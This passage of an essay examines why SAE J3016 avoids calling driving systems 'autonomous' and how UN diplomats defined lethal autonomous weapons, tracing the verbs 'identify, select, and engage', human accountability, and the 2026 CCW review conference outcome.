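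The standard's other reason is that autonomy in law and philosophy means governing oneself. Even the most advanced driving systems do not govern themselves, since they run on algorithms and follow their users' commands. Johnson and Noorman tried to separate the engineers' meaning from the philosophers', while J3016 avoids the confusion by not using the word.

The standard describes who performs which part of the driving, rather than the vehicle's autonomy. It defines the "dynamic driving task" as the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic, which includes steering, braking, and watching for and responding to hazards, but not choosing the destination. At level 2, the system can steer and control speed together, but the driver must watch the road and supervise. At level 3, the system does the whole driving task under certain conditions, but someone must be ready to take over when prompted.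 At level 4, the system can also bring the car to a safe state if nobody takes over.

These definitions are functional, and their main purpose is to show drivers, manufacturers and regulators where the human role begins and ends. A driver who hears that a car has a level 2 system should learn that they must keep watching the road, which they would not learn from hearing that the car "decides when to brake". The levels describe what the manufacturer designed a feature to do, so a level 2 system that brakes perfectly for a month is still level 2, and a driver who concluded that it no longer needed supervision would be making a dangerous mistake.

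J3016 objects to a word that made driving systems' decisions sound more independent than they are, but it does not forbid people to say that these systems make decisions. Its complaint is narrower than Hill's and easier to act on, because the standard offers more exact replacement terms.

### Weapons that select and people who decide

Diplomats kept the word "autonomous" for weapons. They discuss autonomous weapons under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and in 2019 the treaty's group of governmental experts agreed on eleven guiding principles. One is that policymakers should not anthropomorphise these emerging technologies. Another is that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, since accountability cannot pass to machines.

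The principle about anthropomorphism doesn't define the term or list words to avoid. The neighbouring principle suggests its purpose. A general who could say that the weapon chose its own target might seem to have an excuse, and the experts wanted to rule out that excuse in advance, whether or not the machine had left a responsibility gap. The principle guides policy and is compatible with saying that a weapon selects a target.

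Later drafts divide the verbs in this way. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December working draft, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening. It mentions only decisions by states, parties to a conflict and individuals, who remain accountable "for their decisions" about the weapons. It also places the obligations of humanitarian law on them and "not on machines". The draft doesn't repeat the warning about anthropomorphism, but its verbs are consistent with it.

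Under the draft, a system still counts as autonomous if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. Hill might say that the operator had made the decision earlier, but the diplomats did not need to settle that. Whoever made the decision, the person who activates the weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains. The article adds that autonomous weapons need not use AI. A weapon that fires when a sensor reading matches a stored description can therefore count as autonomous. If it compares no alternatives, it selects a target without making a decision in the technical sense.

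An earlier version of the definition required only that a system could "select and engage" a target. Whether to add "identify" was among the issues delegates debated most during one week of talks, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. An extra verb can narrow the definition, because a weapon has to perform every task it lists.

According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chair said in September 2026, as it was finishing its work, that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole definition and that the purpose a system was designed for makes no difference. The group had considered proposals based on purpose or primary function but had not adopted them. J3016 takes the opposite approach. The difference makes sense because a driver needs to know what a manufacturer has designed a car to do safely, but under a purpose-based definition a state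 could avoid restrictions on a weapon by announcing a harmless purpose for it.

The chair also distinguished between a group of targets that military personnel have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation, and a class of targets from which the system selects what to attack. A system still falls within the definition when it is used against a class. Personnel who pick out a formation have chosen what the weapon is to attack, like the investor who gives a broker an order. If they specify only "armoured vehicles", they have set a rule, as a parliament does, and the machine's selection determines which vehicles, and so which crews, it hits.

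In the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair says that the expert group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Turkey said for the record that it considered the definition descriptive and that the agreed elements created no new legal obligations.

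The review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. It gave the experts two more years to work out an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The United States and Russia opposed binding rules, which most countries wanted. Humanitarian law already applies to anyone who uses autonomous weapons, but states have not yet agreed on specific prohibitions for machines that select their own targets.
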